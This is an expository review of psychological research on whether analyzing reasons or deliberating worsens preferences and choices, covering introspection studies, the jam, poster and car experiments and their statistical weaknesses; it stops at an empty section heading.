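# Evidence that analyzing reasons and deliberating can worsen preferences and choices

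## What counts as a worse preference or a worse choice

For about half a century, psychologists and economists have collected cases in which people who think harder about what they want end up with something worse. In a typical experiment, some participants analyze reasons, which means they state, usually in writing, why they like or dislike something before they judge or choose it. In other experiments they deliberate, weighing options or arguments slowly and consciously, alone or in a group. The experimenters compare them with people who relied on intuition, a quick judgment made without awareness of the steps behind it, or with people who spent the same amount of time on something unrelated. Sometimes the people who thought less did better. How much that matters depends on what "better" meant in the experiment, which isn't always obvious.

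People facing a hard choice are usually advised to analyze their reasons. When the scientist Joseph Priestley was deciding whether to give up a comfortable life in Leeds to become librarian to Lord Shelburne, he asked the American statesman Benjamin Franklin what to do. Franklin's 1772 letter to Priestley describes a procedure for deciding but doesn't recommend a choice. The procedure is to divide half a sheet of paper into two columns, one for and one against, note down the motives as they occur over three or four days, and find where the balance lies. Franklin thought hard cases are hard because the reasons on both sides are never in mind together, so a person's inclination changes with whichever reasons are present, and writing them down keeps them all in view. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* recounts that Priestley took the job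 after almost six months, and that Charles Darwin later drew up similar columns headed "Marry" and "Not Marry".

In *Decision making*, the psychologists Janis and Mann (1977) built a theory around much the same advice Franklin had given two centuries earlier. They argued that people who consider their options carefully before committing themselves are less likely to regret the choice. In their account, even worry can be useful, because a person who can imagine regretting a decision will hesitate to rush it.

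Franklin's columns and the theory of careful choice share the assumption that the reasons a person can write down are the ones that matter, and that the person gives them roughly their proper weight. In the year *Decision making* was published, two other psychologists gave grounds for doubting this.

### Why introspection might fail

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes that produce their judgments. People notice that they like something, but not how the liking came about. When asked why, they report what seems a sensible cause of such a liking rather than a memory of the process.

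Their best-known demonstration took place in a bargain store near Ann Arbor, Michigan. They laid four pairs of nylon stockings on a table and asked 52 shoppers which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 12 percent of shoppers chose the pair on the far left, 17 percent the next, 31 percent the third and 40 percent the pair on the far right. When asked why, shoppers cited the knit or the sheerness. None mentioned the pair's position, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the interviewers raised it.

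People also make the opposite error, citing causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor, and 55 percent of them reported that the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. But students who watched without the noise rated the film no higher. Nisbett and Wilson had also expected the noise to affect the ratings. In both kinds of error, people judge a cause by how plausible it sounds.

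The most telling evidence came from a study in which women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied whether the file mentioned details such as the applicant's good looks, excellent grades or a spilled cup of coffee. This let them measure how much each detail affected the readers' judgments and compare that with how much the readers thought it had. They expressed the match as a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when one rises as the other falls. The readers' reports correlated .94 with the true effects for judgments of the applicant's intelligence, but .14 for her sympathy, .11 for her flexibility and −.31 for how much they liked her. A separate group, who never saw the file and guessed how such details would affect someone, were about as accurate as the readers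 on every judgment. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the readers had no inside knowledge to draw on. The readers were right about intelligence because everybody knows what is supposed to count as a sign of it.

Some critics soon reanalyzed the counsellor study, objected to its statistical tests and found signs that the readers had some access to their own cognitive processes. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the review of earlier research selective and argued that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted. Nisbett and Wilson had admitted that shoppers might deny an effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that they themselves had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong.

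Wilson later granted, in *Strangers to Ourselves* (2002), that no sentient person could believe an extreme version of the claim, and that the line he and Nisbett had drawn between mental contents (which people can observe) and mental processes (which they cannot) does not hold up well. He instead distinguished responses produced by unconscious processes, whose causes people have to guess, from those produced by conscious thought, whose causes people do know. About the latter, he wrote, the 1977 argument "was wrong". A customer who orders chicken because she thinks it would be healthier than a burger can say why, although she may not know what made her think of health. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the stocking study, goes further and argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. A shopper might accurately describe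 how she compared the stockings without knowing what caused her to favour one pair.

The largest recent test found even more support for the accuracy of introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between movies, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers calculated the weights that best explained each person's choices. Stated and calculated weights correlated .80 and .86 on average in two studies of homes and .57 for movies. Participants also described their own decision-making more accurately than outsiders did, even though the outsiders had seen all their choices and could earn money for good guesses. Morris and colleagues attribute the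 less favorable early results partly to researchers' assumption that everyone adds up all the attributes. Only 40 percent of these participants did. The rest took shortcuts, such as going by a single attribute, and a researcher who ignores the shortcuts may mark an accurate report as an error.

Farber (2026) found conflicting evidence in a thesis on food choice with 471 participants. Only 12.9 percent ranked first the attribute that had the most weight in their choices. Random guessing among the nine attributes would be right about 11 percent of the time. But Farber inferred the weights from only 27 choices per person, so some of the mismatch is probably noise.

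The findings on homes and on stockings are easier to reconcile than they look. Morris and colleagues gave people a list of labelled attributes that covered every difference between the homes. No such list included the position of a stocking, and none includes whatever makes a painting pleasing. The remaining worry is narrower than the one raised in 1977, but still serious for anyone who lists pros and cons. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, imagine a viewer who likes a Monet on sight. Asked why, the viewer finds it easiest to mention the dull subject, a haystack, and some unpleasing colours. A viewer who trusts these reasons may stop liking the painting.

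### Preferences made on the spot

Many psychologists think that people often have no stored preference to consult. They form one when someone asks for it, out of whatever is in view or comes to mind, a process called preference construction. The stocking shoppers are a clear case, since nobody can have walked into the store already preferring one of four identical pairs. This makes it harder to say whether a preference that changes under analysis has become worse. If a viewer had a stored preference for the Monet, we could say that analysis led the viewer to misread it.

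The economist Schilbach (2020), in *Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences*, a lecture at MIT, pairs the stocking paper with work by Dan Ariely and colleagues on what they call coherent arbitrariness. In their best-known experiment, students first considered whether they would buy various goods at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered more, yet students still ranked the goods consistently, offering more for a better wine than for a lesser one. The ranking alone would not reveal that a meaningless number had affected the prices.

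If people form a preference only when asked for it, then asking after ten minutes of written analysis produces a different preference from asking straight away, and neither is automatically the real one. The options can't settle which is real when they have no universal objective value. Lee and Hare (2023), in *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making*, observe that decisions between such options are perhaps the most common kind.

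Wilson and colleagues get round this by explicitly assuming that people, when they don't analyze their reasons, tend to weight the attributes of things in ways that lead to choices they are content with, even if they couldn't say what the weights are. Analysis then disturbs those weights. The assumption is reasonable for posters and jam, which people have had years of practice choosing, but weaker for a first mortgage. Wilson and colleagues also concede that a preference formed after analysis might be better informed and less impulsive. A change of mind is therefore not evidence of harm, and to show harm an experimenter needs some measure of whether one preference or choice is better than another.

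### The yardsticks and how they mislead

The most famous result in the field is based on agreement with experts. Students who wrote down their reasons for liking strawberry jams agreed less with trained tasters than students who did not. This standard is convenient because the experimenter has the right answer in advance, but a person who disagrees with experts about jam may simply have a different taste. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge this, asking what harm there is if the experts prefer one brand and we prefer another. The problem is worse when the experimenters set the standard themselves. The MIT Press Reader points out that in some studies of choosing a car, the experimenters counted cupholders as heavily as fuel economy, so a participant who cared about fuel economy could have a good reason to choose a car that was scored as wrong.

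Measuring satisfaction later lets people judge their own choices. Wilson and colleagues did this by letting students take a poster home and telephoning them some weeks later. The difficulty is that people get used to things. Wilson (2011), in *The Social Psychological Narrative, or, What Is Social Psychology, Anyway?*, describes research showing that people overestimate how strongly and how long events will affect them, and recover from bad ones sooner than they expect. Someone who chose the worse of two apartments but has got used to it by the end of the month will report no problem to a researcher who calls then.

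Regret has a further flaw as a measure of how good a choice was. In *Regret in Decision Making*, Connolly and Zeelenberg (2002) split regret into a comparison of the outcome with what might have been and self-blame for having chosen badly. Deliberating carefully could reduce the self-blame without improving the outcome. So Janis and Mann may be right that careful people regret less, even if Franklin's columns of pros and cons don't lead anyone to a better job.

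Preferences can also be judged by their stability over time, on the view that a preference which is gone by next week was never worth acting on. In earlier experiments, Wilson and his colleagues had found that attitudes people stated after analyzing reasons predicted their later behaviour poorly, as if people had gone back to weighing things as they had before. But a bad habit can be stable, and a person who learns something ought to change. Only a record made at the time can show whether a preference has lasted, because people may misremember what they used to think. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which high school students discussed the busing of pupils for racial integration with a well-prepared persuader planted among them. Most of those who had favoured busing turned against it. When the experimenters asked them to recall their original opinions, they remembered, on average,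 having opposed it from the start, although the experimenters had told them that they held the original answers and would check.

Accuracy is the most reliable standard when a question has a right answer, as with a forecast, a logic problem or a disputed fact. But it reveals little about how the person reached the answer. In the counsellor study, the readers were almost perfectly accurate about intelligence, and so were people who had never read the file. The larger problem is that if most everyday decisions have no objectively correct answer, we may not learn much about choosing a career or a spouse from experiments on the minority that do.

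Mood is the natural measure when people think about their own lives, and thinking about one's troubles can make one feel worse, but a worse mood doesn't necessarily mean worse judgment. In *Self-Knowledge*, a review of the research, Wilson and Dunn (2004) note that it is not always to people's advantage to see themselves exactly as they are, which implies that a flattering mistake can be pleasant and even useful. Conversely, an honest look at a failing marriage may upset someone that evening and still be the best thing they do that year, so the result depends heavily on when the experimenter measures mood.

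Some researchers grade the decision process instead of the outcome. *Regret Aversion and Decision Process Quality*, for instance, treats gathering more information and taking longer as signs of a better process. That may be sensible for other purposes, but it can't test whether deliberating worsens choices, because it assumes that more thought is better.

### How to read the experiments

People who agonize over their choices may well be less happy with them, but this doesn't show that agonizing is the cause, since hard choices and unhappy temperaments both lead people to agonize. Experiments address this problem by randomly assigning some people to write down reasons and others to do a filler task, so that any other initial differences between the groups are due to chance. Common sense is a poor substitute for such tests. Wilson gives the example of D.A.R.E., an anti-drug program that 70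 percent of American schools adopted before anyone had tested it properly. When researchers did, they found no benefit and a hint that it increased drinking and smoking.

The effect size, written d, is the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the spread of scores within them. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At 0.5, the average member of the higher group scores above roughly 69 percent of the lower group, so many people don't follow the overall pattern. An effect is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce a difference at least that big less than 5 percent of the time. Small studies reach this threshold only when the measured effect is large. The poster experiment had 43 participants, and with that many people split into two groups, d has to exceed about 0.6. If the true effect is smaller, the only significant results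 from studies of that size will be those that overestimate it by chance.

This kind of luck does the most damage when combined with publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish results that fit the hypothesis and leave the rest unpublished. For example, Nisbett and Wilson described in their 1977 paper how experimenters who had changed people's behaviour rarely reported whether it matched what those people said about their feelings, so they wrote to ask. Only three still had the figures, and in all three cases the correlation was close to zero. Two leading researchers, Elliot Aronson and Philip Zimbardo, added that when they had asked participants to explain their behaviour, the answers bore no resemblance to the theory.

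Researchers in this field can measure a "better" choice in many ways. If thinking makes no difference, an experimenter who tries five independent measures still has about a 23 percent chance of finding a statistically significant effect on at least one. The main remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publicly record their hypothesis, sample size and method of analysis before they collect any data.

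Replication means running an experiment again with new people. If a large preregistered replication finds no effect where a small early study found a striking one, the replication usually deserves more weight, though it can also fail for mundane reasons, such as using posters that students no longer like. A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies into one estimate that is more precise than any single study's, but it cannot recover results that nobody published.

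## Writing down reasons before choosing jams, courses and posters

In the best-known early study, Wilson and Schooler (1991, *Thinking too much*) asked 49 college students to taste five strawberry jams and say how much they liked each. Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. The other half wrote about why they had chosen their major, so both groups spent time writing reasons, but only one wrote about jam.

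The jams ranged from good to poor according to seven trained tasters, whose ratings appeared in the magazine *Consumer Reports*. Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel describe a version of the procedure for teaching in JoVE, a journal of filmed laboratory methods. To discourage students from trying to please the experimenter, the experimenter discards the sheet of reasons, and a second experimenter, who doesn't know which group a student is in, hands out an anonymous questionnaire with a nine-point scale for each jam. Agreement with the tasters is the correlation between each student's ranking of the jams and the tasters' ranking.

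The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks report in an MIT Press Reader article that the correlation with the experts' ranking was .55 for students who had not analyzed their reasons and .11 for those who had. A student who copied the experts' ranking but swapped the first and third jams would score .60, and one who swapped the first and fourth would score .10. Because such small changes in a ranking of five make a big difference, any one student's score means little. A student who ranked the jams at random would typically score about .5 above or below zero, but averaging over about 25 students reduces that chance variation to about .1. The students who wrote reasons therefore agreed with the experts hardly more than random rankings would have, while the others agreed far more than chance can explain.

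In Wilson and Schooler's larger second study, 243 students considered courses they could take the following semester. Wilson and Schooler compared their choices with other students' evaluations of those courses. Some participants analyzed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with the evaluations than a control group's did.

Wilson and Schooler think analyzing reasons worsened choices by drawing people's attention to poor criteria, which they then used, and rating every attribute worsened them by making the courses look more alike. For example, suppose a student normally judges courses by the lecturer, and rates one lecturer 9 out of 10 and another 3, a gap of six points. If the student also rates the workload, hour, reading list and room, and gives both courses about 5 on each, the five ratings average about 5.8 for one course and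 4.6 for the other. The gap shrinks to about 1.2 points, and rating the lower-scoring course's room three points higher would halve it.

Rating everything is closer to Franklin's advice than writing down a few reasons, because he used columns to see all the considerations together. But he also told Priestley to judge the weight of each entry, and a person who fills in a long form and treats every line as equal skips that step.

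### A poster to take home

People aren't harmed by disagreeing with a panel of tasters about jam, so Wilson and colleagues designed their poster experiment to let people judge their own choices. The participants, 43 women studying at the University of Virginia, each sat about three metres from five posters. Two showed paintings, Monet's water lilies and Van Gogh's irises, which had done well in a pretest. The other three were humorous and had done much worse: a cartoon of animals in a hot-air balloon, and two photographs of cats with the captions "Gimme a Break" and "One Step at a Time".

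Half of the women, chosen at random, were given half a page per poster to write why they liked or disliked it. The experimenter said this was only to organize their thoughts and that nobody would collect the answers. The control group wrote about their major, their choice of university and their career plans. The experimenter, who did not know the hypothesis, then dropped the women's reasons into a trash can, and everyone rated the posters anonymously.

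The experimenter then surprised each woman by telling her she could take a poster home, and left the room while she picked one. The posters were rolled up in bins with only the blank side showing, so when the experimenter returned, she couldn't see which one the woman had chosen. The researchers determined the choices later by counting the posters that were left.

| Poster | Liking (1–9), control group | Liking (1–9), after reasons | Chose it, control group | Chose it, after reasons |
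|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 7.48 | 6.59 | 62% | 41% |
| Van Gogh | 6.62 | 5.50 | 33% | 23% |
| Balloon cartoon | 3.88 | 6.17 | 0% | 9% |
| Cat, "Gimme a Break" | 4.00 | 5.39 | 0% | 18% |
| Cat, "One Step at a Time" | 3.76 | 4.83 | 5% | 9% |

Women who analyzed their reasons chose each of the two art posters less often, and each of the three humorous ones more often, than women in the control group. In the control group, 20 of 21 women (95 percent) took home an art poster, compared with 14 of 22 (64 percent) in the reasons group. Still, the Monet was the favourite in both groups, and the exercise seems to have led only about one woman in three to choose a different kind of poster.

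The researchers telephoned at the end of the semester, on average 25 days after the choice, and reached 40 of the women. A caller who didn't know which group they had been in asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they meant to keep it over the summer, how much they liked it now, and how much money they would sell it for. To check that they had the poster, the caller had them read out the manufacturer's name from the bottom.

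Wilson and colleagues converted the answers to standard scores, which show how far each person was above or below the study's average. The control group averaged .26 and the reasons group −.26. The difference was statistically significant (p = .02, where the usual threshold is .05), with a d of roughly 0.7. That is barely above the minimum of about 0.6 required for significance in a study of this size, so the true effect may well be smaller.

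Wilson and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations. When they chose, the women who analyzed their reasons liked their posters slightly more than the control group liked theirs, so they had not been unenthusiastic from the start. The gap between a woman's highest and lowest rating was about the same in both groups, so analyzing reasons, unlike rating every attribute of a course, had not made the options seem more alike. The result also went against people's well-known tendency to talk themselves into liking whatever they have chosen, which should have helped both groups feel better about their posters.

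### From reasons to regret

Wilson and colleagues explain the result as a sequence. A woman likes the Monet poster, largely for qualities she would struggle to put into words, but the reasons she writes down are ones that are easy to say and sound sensible. The features she has written about now count for more in her judgment (their attribute weight has gone up). She adopts the opinion they imply and chooses a cat poster. At home she doesn't keep going through her reasons, so they fade. She goes back to judging pictures as she always has, and again prefers the Monet to the poster she chose.

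According to Wilson and Dunn, these effects occur only if people don't realize how incomplete their reasons are. A woman who knew that her list left out most of what she liked about the Monet would put little weight on the list.

Some invented numbers make the sequence easier to follow. Say that the Monet scores 9 on the feeling it gives her and 5 on features she can describe, and a cat poster scores 4 on feeling and 8 on describable features. (Cats have expressions and captions, and one can explain a joke.) Her liking for a poster is an average of the two scores, weighted by how much each counts. Normally feeling gets a weight of 0.8 and describable features 0.2:

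- Monet: 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 5 = 8.2
- Cat: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8

Writing down reasons reverses the weights:

- Monet: 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8
- Cat: 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 8 = 7.2

She chooses the cat poster, and at that moment she does prefer it. Three weeks later, her weights have returned to what they were before, although the posters are the same and she has learned nothing new about them. The cat poster is now worth 4.8 to her, and she could have had one worth 8.2.

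The weights have to move a long way before the choice changes, though they needn't reverse completely. With these scores, the Monet stays ahead as long as feeling keeps more than 37.5 percent of the weight. At equal weights the Monet gets 7 and the cat 6, so she still picks the Monet, but its lead has fallen from 3.4 points to 1. The actual ratings shifted in a similar way. Women in the control group rated the art posters 3.2 points above the humorous ones on average, while women who had analyzed their reasons rated them only 0.6 points higher. A shift of that size would change only a minority of choices, as happened.

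There is decent evidence for the early steps. The women gave an average of 2.85 reasons per poster, mostly about the colours and other visible content, and an assistant sorted the reasons into favourable and unfavourable. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters (1.95) as for disliking them (0.92), compared with 1.59 and 1.20 for the art posters. The reasons therefore favoured the humorous posters more strongly, although the control group overwhelmingly preferred the art. The assistant also coded how much liking each woman's reasons implied. These scores had an average correlation of .93 with her later ratings and a correlation of .58 with the poster she took.

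A correlation of .93 doesn't by itself show that the reasons shaped the liking, because a woman who already likes a poster will write nice things about it. The shift in weights is believable because assignment was random and the women who wrote no reasons liked different posters.

The last step, in which the old weights return, is less well supported. Women who analyzed their reasons and still took an art poster were less satisfied with it than women in the control group who took one (an average of −.10 against .23), although they had liked their posters more when they chose them (8.50 against 7.85). If regret came only from having picked the wrong kind of poster, the two groups should have been equally content. The unhappiest women were, as predicted, those who had analyzed their reasons and taken a humorous poster, at −.45, but the caller reached only six of them. Wilson and colleagues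 admit that these comparisons are hard to interpret, because the women chose their own posters and only one woman in the control group chose a humorous one. Still, something besides a switched choice seems to have lowered satisfaction. Perhaps a woman who has written down what is wrong with a Monet keeps noticing it, in which case the reasons she wrote down don't fade.

### When reasons and feelings conflict

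Wilson and colleagues accept that people often come up with reasons for whatever they already like. They quote Franklin, who wrote, "So convenient a thing it is to be a reasonable creature", because one can always find a reason for what one has a mind to do. On their account, analysis changes a preference only when the reasons that come to mind most easily happen to conflict with the feeling. The reasons don't have to be correct. Someone who likes a painting, and says it's because of the nice colours, will go on liking it even if the colours had nothing to do with it.

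Some objects leave little room for conflict, such as Wilson and colleagues' example of a can opener, which people like for a few reasons they can easily state. Morris and colleagues described homes to people by nine labelled attributes. These homes are presumably more like can openers than Monets, since people could say fairly accurately how much each attribute had counted.

Wilson and Dunn describe research by Sander Koole and colleagues on a preference that nobody could justify, people's fondness for the letters of their own names. The fondness disappears when people consider why they like the letters, presumably because "it's in my name" doesn't strike anyone as a good reason for liking the letter K. This fits the theory, since analysis weakened a preference whose cause people didn't put into words, just as it did with the Monet. But few of us would say that people's opinions of the letters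 became worse, which complicates the theory's moral. Whether the loss matters depends on whether the unspoken influence was worth having.

Knowing more about a subject should offer some protection against the effects of analyzing reasons. Wilson and colleagues took this idea from an earlier study of political attitudes by Wilson, Kraft and Dunn (1989). In that study, analyzing reasons changed the attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not those of knowledgeable people. The less knowledgeable people were more likely to think of reasons that contradicted one another and their initial attitude.

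A simple calculation shows why giving reasons would be more likely to change the attitudes of people with contradictory beliefs. Suppose someone holds ten beliefs about a politician, and three come to mind at random when she is asked for reasons. If nine of the ten are favourable, at least two of the three must be, and her opinion will change little. If only six are favourable, there is a one-in-three chance that at least two of the three will be unfavourable, and she may then withdraw her support without having learned anything new.

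In the poster study, Wilson and colleagues used the number of art courses a woman had taken, which they knew for 35 of the 43, as a rough measure of knowledge. Among women with less training, the art posters had an average rating of 7.39 in the control group and 5.56 in the reasons group, while the humorous posters averaged 3.63 and 6.08, so the reasons group rated them above the art. Among women with more training, ratings of the art posters hardly differed between the groups (6.25 and 6.50), and ratings of the humorous ones were only somewhat higher in the reasons group (4.97, against 4.17 in the control group). Satisfaction was also much lower in the reasons group than in the control group among women with less training (−.54 and .21), but only slightly lower among the others (−.02 and .14).

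Each trained woman's reasons about an art poster were also more consistent with one another. The share of a woman's reasons on the larger side, for or against a poster, ranges from .5 for an even split to 1 when they all agree. This share averaged .80 for women with more training and .65 for those with less. The two groups barely differed on the humorous posters, as one would expect, since art courses don't cover posters of that kind.

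These results fit the theory, but none of them is firm. The direct tests of whether analysis affected the two groups of women differently gave p-values of .10 for the ratings and .14 for later satisfaction. Wilson and colleagues got a significant result for satisfaction by comparing the untrained women who analyzed their reasons with everyone else combined. That comparison shows that this group was unusually dissatisfied, but it is weaker evidence that training protected the rest. Training also had no detectable effect on which posters the women chose, though so few chose a humorous one that an effect would have been hard to detect.

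### Weights that won't keep still

Wilson and colleagues describe the weights as moving once, towards what is easy to say, and later moving back. Analysis might also make the weights unsteady, so that a person who gives reasons repeatedly judges by different things from one minute to the next. Either change would lower students' agreement with jam experts, so the jam study can't distinguish them.

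In *Reasoning and the weighting of attributes in attitude judgments*, Levine, Halberstadt and Goldstone (1996) had people rate 64 cartoon faces, one for each combination of six features with two versions each, such as a straight or crooked nose. Half the participants thought about why they liked each face before rating it. Having so many ratings from each person let the researchers estimate how much weight that person gave each feature and how consistently. A second study used 60 photographs from a college yearbook. In both studies, people who thought about their reasons weighted the features less consistently.

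In the poster example, a woman who gives feeling a weight of 0.5 on Monday prefers the Monet, by 7 to 6. If she gives it a weight of 0.3 on Tuesday, she prefers the cat, by 6.8 to 6.2. Her choice could change like this even if she analyzed her reasons equally carefully on both days.

Levine and colleagues studied how people weight features, but those weights can change without much change in the overall judgment. Nordgren and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *The Devil Is in the Deliberation*, asked whether deliberation makes the judgments themselves less stable. They point out that bad weighting can still produce stable judgments. Someone who judges apartments entirely by the number of electrical sockets in the kitchen has a silly criterion but will reach the same verdict every time.

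In each of their five experiments, students rated a set of things, then rated them again 40 or 50 minutes later, mixed in with new ones. The scale showed no numbers, which made it hard to remember and repeat an earlier answer. The researchers told some students to think hard and come up with clear reasons before each rating, and told others to go by their first impression. They told each group that new research had shown its method to be more accurate. They then measured how much each rating had changed, on a scale from 0 to 50.

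| What the students rated | Students | Average change, deliberating | Average change, comparison group | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese characters | 32 | 7.85 | 5.83 | .05 |
| Paintings | 73 | 3.82 | 3.09 | .05 |
| Jellybean flavours | 60 | 4.72 | 3.19 | .028 |
| Apartments with nine attributes | 90 | 6.60 | 5.18 | .04 |
| Chinese characters, judged on five features or on one | 93 | 7.25 | 5.61 | .03 |

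The jellybean experiment included a third group who weren't told how to judge. Their ratings changed by 3.44, much like those of students going by first impressions. So deliberating seems to have made ratings less consistent, and going by first impressions gave no special benefit. Half the paintings came from the Museum of Modern Art in New York and half from the Museum of Bad Art in Boston, so the researchers could also check accuracy. Students who deliberated were slightly worse at telling the good paintings from the bad. The jam study would suggest a difference in that direction, but this one was far too small to rule out chance.

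Nordgren and Dijksterhuis also predicted that deliberation would do no harm when there was little to consider. When apartments were described by only three attributes, ratings changed by 4.54 among students who deliberated and by 4.91 among the others, which is no real difference. In the last experiment everyone deliberated, but some students judged the characters only by their symmetry and others by five features at once. The ratings based on symmetry were steadier, which is less surprising because a character's symmetry doesn't change from one rating to the next.

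All five experiments found the effect, but they are weaker evidence than that might suggest. In the first, students took an average of 4.6 seconds to rate a Chinese character when they were deliberating and 2.4 seconds when they weren't, so it tested the effect of only about two extra seconds. The apartment descriptions appeared one attribute at a time, for two seconds each and in random order, so that task was partly a test of memory. Scoring people by how far their ratings move also penalizes those who use more of the scale, even if their order of preference stays the same.

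The p-values are more worrying. The main results all fall between .028 and .05, though the one for paintings is nearer .055 when recalculated, and the test of whether deliberation mattered more for complex apartments than for simple ones gave .06. When an effect is real and the studies are big enough to find it, many of the p-values should be well below .01. However large the true effect, a single experiment has at most about a 27 percent chance of producing a p-value between .01 and .06, so five such results in a row should happen less than once in 600 tries. The usual explanations are publication bias and some freedom in choosing the analysis. The idea may still be right, and the results of Levine and colleagues also support it, but these five experiments add less support than they appear to.

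### Objections to the jam study and limits on the claim

Newell and Shanks examine the jam study in detail because, they say, its conclusions have become folklore. They first note that students' ratings matched their written reasons very closely, as the women's did with the posters. A student who praised a jam for its fruitiness, for example, went on to rate it highly. They think this suggests that the students knew the immediate basis of their ratings, even if the experts would have used a different one. The students may also have felt pressure to be consistent, and adjusted their ratings to fit their reasons if they suspected that someone might compare the two.

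Throwing the reasons away should have relieved some of the pressure to look consistent. The poster study answers the objection better, because the women chose with nobody watching and had to live with the poster they took home. Women who only wanted to look consistent on a questionnaire had no need to choose a cat poster. The study doesn't rule out a private wish to be consistent with one's own reasons, but that is hardly a rival explanation, since Wilson and colleagues also argue that people change their minds to fit what they have just written.

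The second objection, that the students were explaining flavours from memory, is harder to set aside. Most of them tasted all five jams before they wrote anything, so they may well have fallen back on whatever was easiest to remember, such as a jam's lumpiness. According to a footnote in the original paper, five students in an early version wrote their reasons straight after tasting each jam, and they agreed with the experts more closely. That is a very small group, and Newell and Shanks draw no firm conclusion. Still, some of the drop from .55 to .11 may be due to the difficulty of remembering the jams rather than to analyzing reasons. The poster study doesn't have this problem, because the posters were in front of the women as they wrote.

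Newell and Shanks also complain that the study doesn't explain where the better judgments came from. The students who wrote no reasons ranked the jams much as the experts did, and the experts were presumably evaluating what they tasted. If the students were doing something similar, it is misleading to describe them as not thinking. This objection seems right, because the experiments compare judgments made with and without first writing reasons. They don't support the idea that people judge well unconsciously once they stop thinking consciously. Researchers have tested that idea separately, by distracting people while they are supposed to be deciding.

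Wilson and Schooler concluded only that "at least at times, the unexamined choice is worth making". Two years later, Wilson and colleagues said they were not attacking introspection in general. Examining the reasons for unpleasant or unfair feelings, such as a fear of public speaking or a racial prejudice, might usefully weaken them through the same process that spoils a liking for Monet. In earlier experiments, paying attention to feelings without asking why had not disrupted attitudes in the same way.

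They also conceded that their participants had thought only briefly, and that longer, deeper analysis might have worked better. Their only evidence on this came from a study of dating relationships, in which Wilson and Kraft had people analyze their reasons on four separate occasions. Attitudes changed about as much as they did after a single session. This is evidence against the idea that people need only a little practice, but four short sessions are much less than the months Priestley spent on his decision.

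Halberstadt and Wilson (2008) later argued in *Reflections on Conscious Reflection* that analytic thought is neither wholly good nor wholly bad. They think people are right to trust their intuitions in some circumstances, but note that prejudice and irrelevant information can distort those intuitions without people noticing. By then, researchers had moved from studying preferences to studying predictions, such as who will win a basketball game, which can be checked against the outcome.

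The two experiments that made the idea famous are more than thirty years old and have little support from independent replications. A brief search found no direct replication of the poster study, successful or failed. The JoVE version of the jam study is a teaching protocol rather than a replication. Among the studies that Nordgren and Dijksterhuis cite, the closest to the poster study is a 2006 experiment by Dijksterhuis and van Olden. It also measured people's satisfaction after a choice, but it mainly examined the effect of distracting them before they chose.

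## Choosing cars and apartments after distraction instead of thought

Wilson and Schooler claimed only that analyzing reasons can sometimes worsen a choice. The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis went further and argued that people facing a complicated choice do best when they are distracted from thinking about it. The best-known evidence is in *On Making the Right Choice* (Dijksterhuis, Bos and colleagues, 2006), a report in *Science* that the BBC covered under the headline "Sleep on it, decision-makers told".

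In the main experiment, participants read 12 facts about each of four fictional cars. The facts appeared one at a time, and each described a good feature (such as high fuel economy) or a bad one (such as no cupholders). One car had nine good features, two had six and one had three. Some participants then had four minutes to think about the cars. Others spent the four minutes solving anagrams, knowing that they would have to choose a car afterwards. Then everyone picked a favourite.

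According to the MIT Press Reader, 60 percent of the people distracted with anagrams chose the best car, the one with nine good features, compared with 25 percent of those who had thought about their choice. With four cars to choose from, the thinkers did no better than chance. But each group had only about 20 people, so the difference was roughly 12 people against 5. When other participants read just four facts per car, those who thought about them generally picked the best one. A second experiment, in which 12 to 14 people per group rated the cars instead of choosing one, produced the same pattern.

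Dijksterhuis and colleagues also questioned shoppers leaving IKEA, where people mostly buy furniture, and the Bijenkorf, a department store where they mostly buy simpler things such as clothes. They asked shoppers how much they had thought about their purchase beforehand, then called a few weeks later to ask how satisfied they were with it. Those who had thought less were more satisfied among IKEA shoppers but less satisfied among Bijenkorf shoppers. However, the study had only 27 shoppers from each store, and the researchers didn't assign them to think more or less, so those who thought longer about a sofa may have faced a harder choice.

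Dijksterhuis and Nordgren (2006) set out the ideas behind these studies as unconscious thought theory. They define unconscious thought as work the mind does on a problem while attention is elsewhere. For example, a person who can't decide between the Costa Brava and Tuscany might forget about the question for two days and then suddenly know it will be Tuscany. According to the theory, conscious thought is precise and can follow rules, such as a maximum price, but it can handle only a few facts at once. When there are many facts, people thinking consciously leave some out and give others too much weight, much as Wilson and Schooler thought people do when they write down their reasons. Unconscious thought is less precise, but it can combine a large number of facts into one impression, so it works equally well for simple and complicated choices. It follows that people should think hard about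 simple purchases, such as oven mitts, and leave complicated ones, such as houses, to unconscious thought. Dijksterhuis and colleagues saw no reason why this shouldn't also apply to political and managerial decisions.

### Problems with the design

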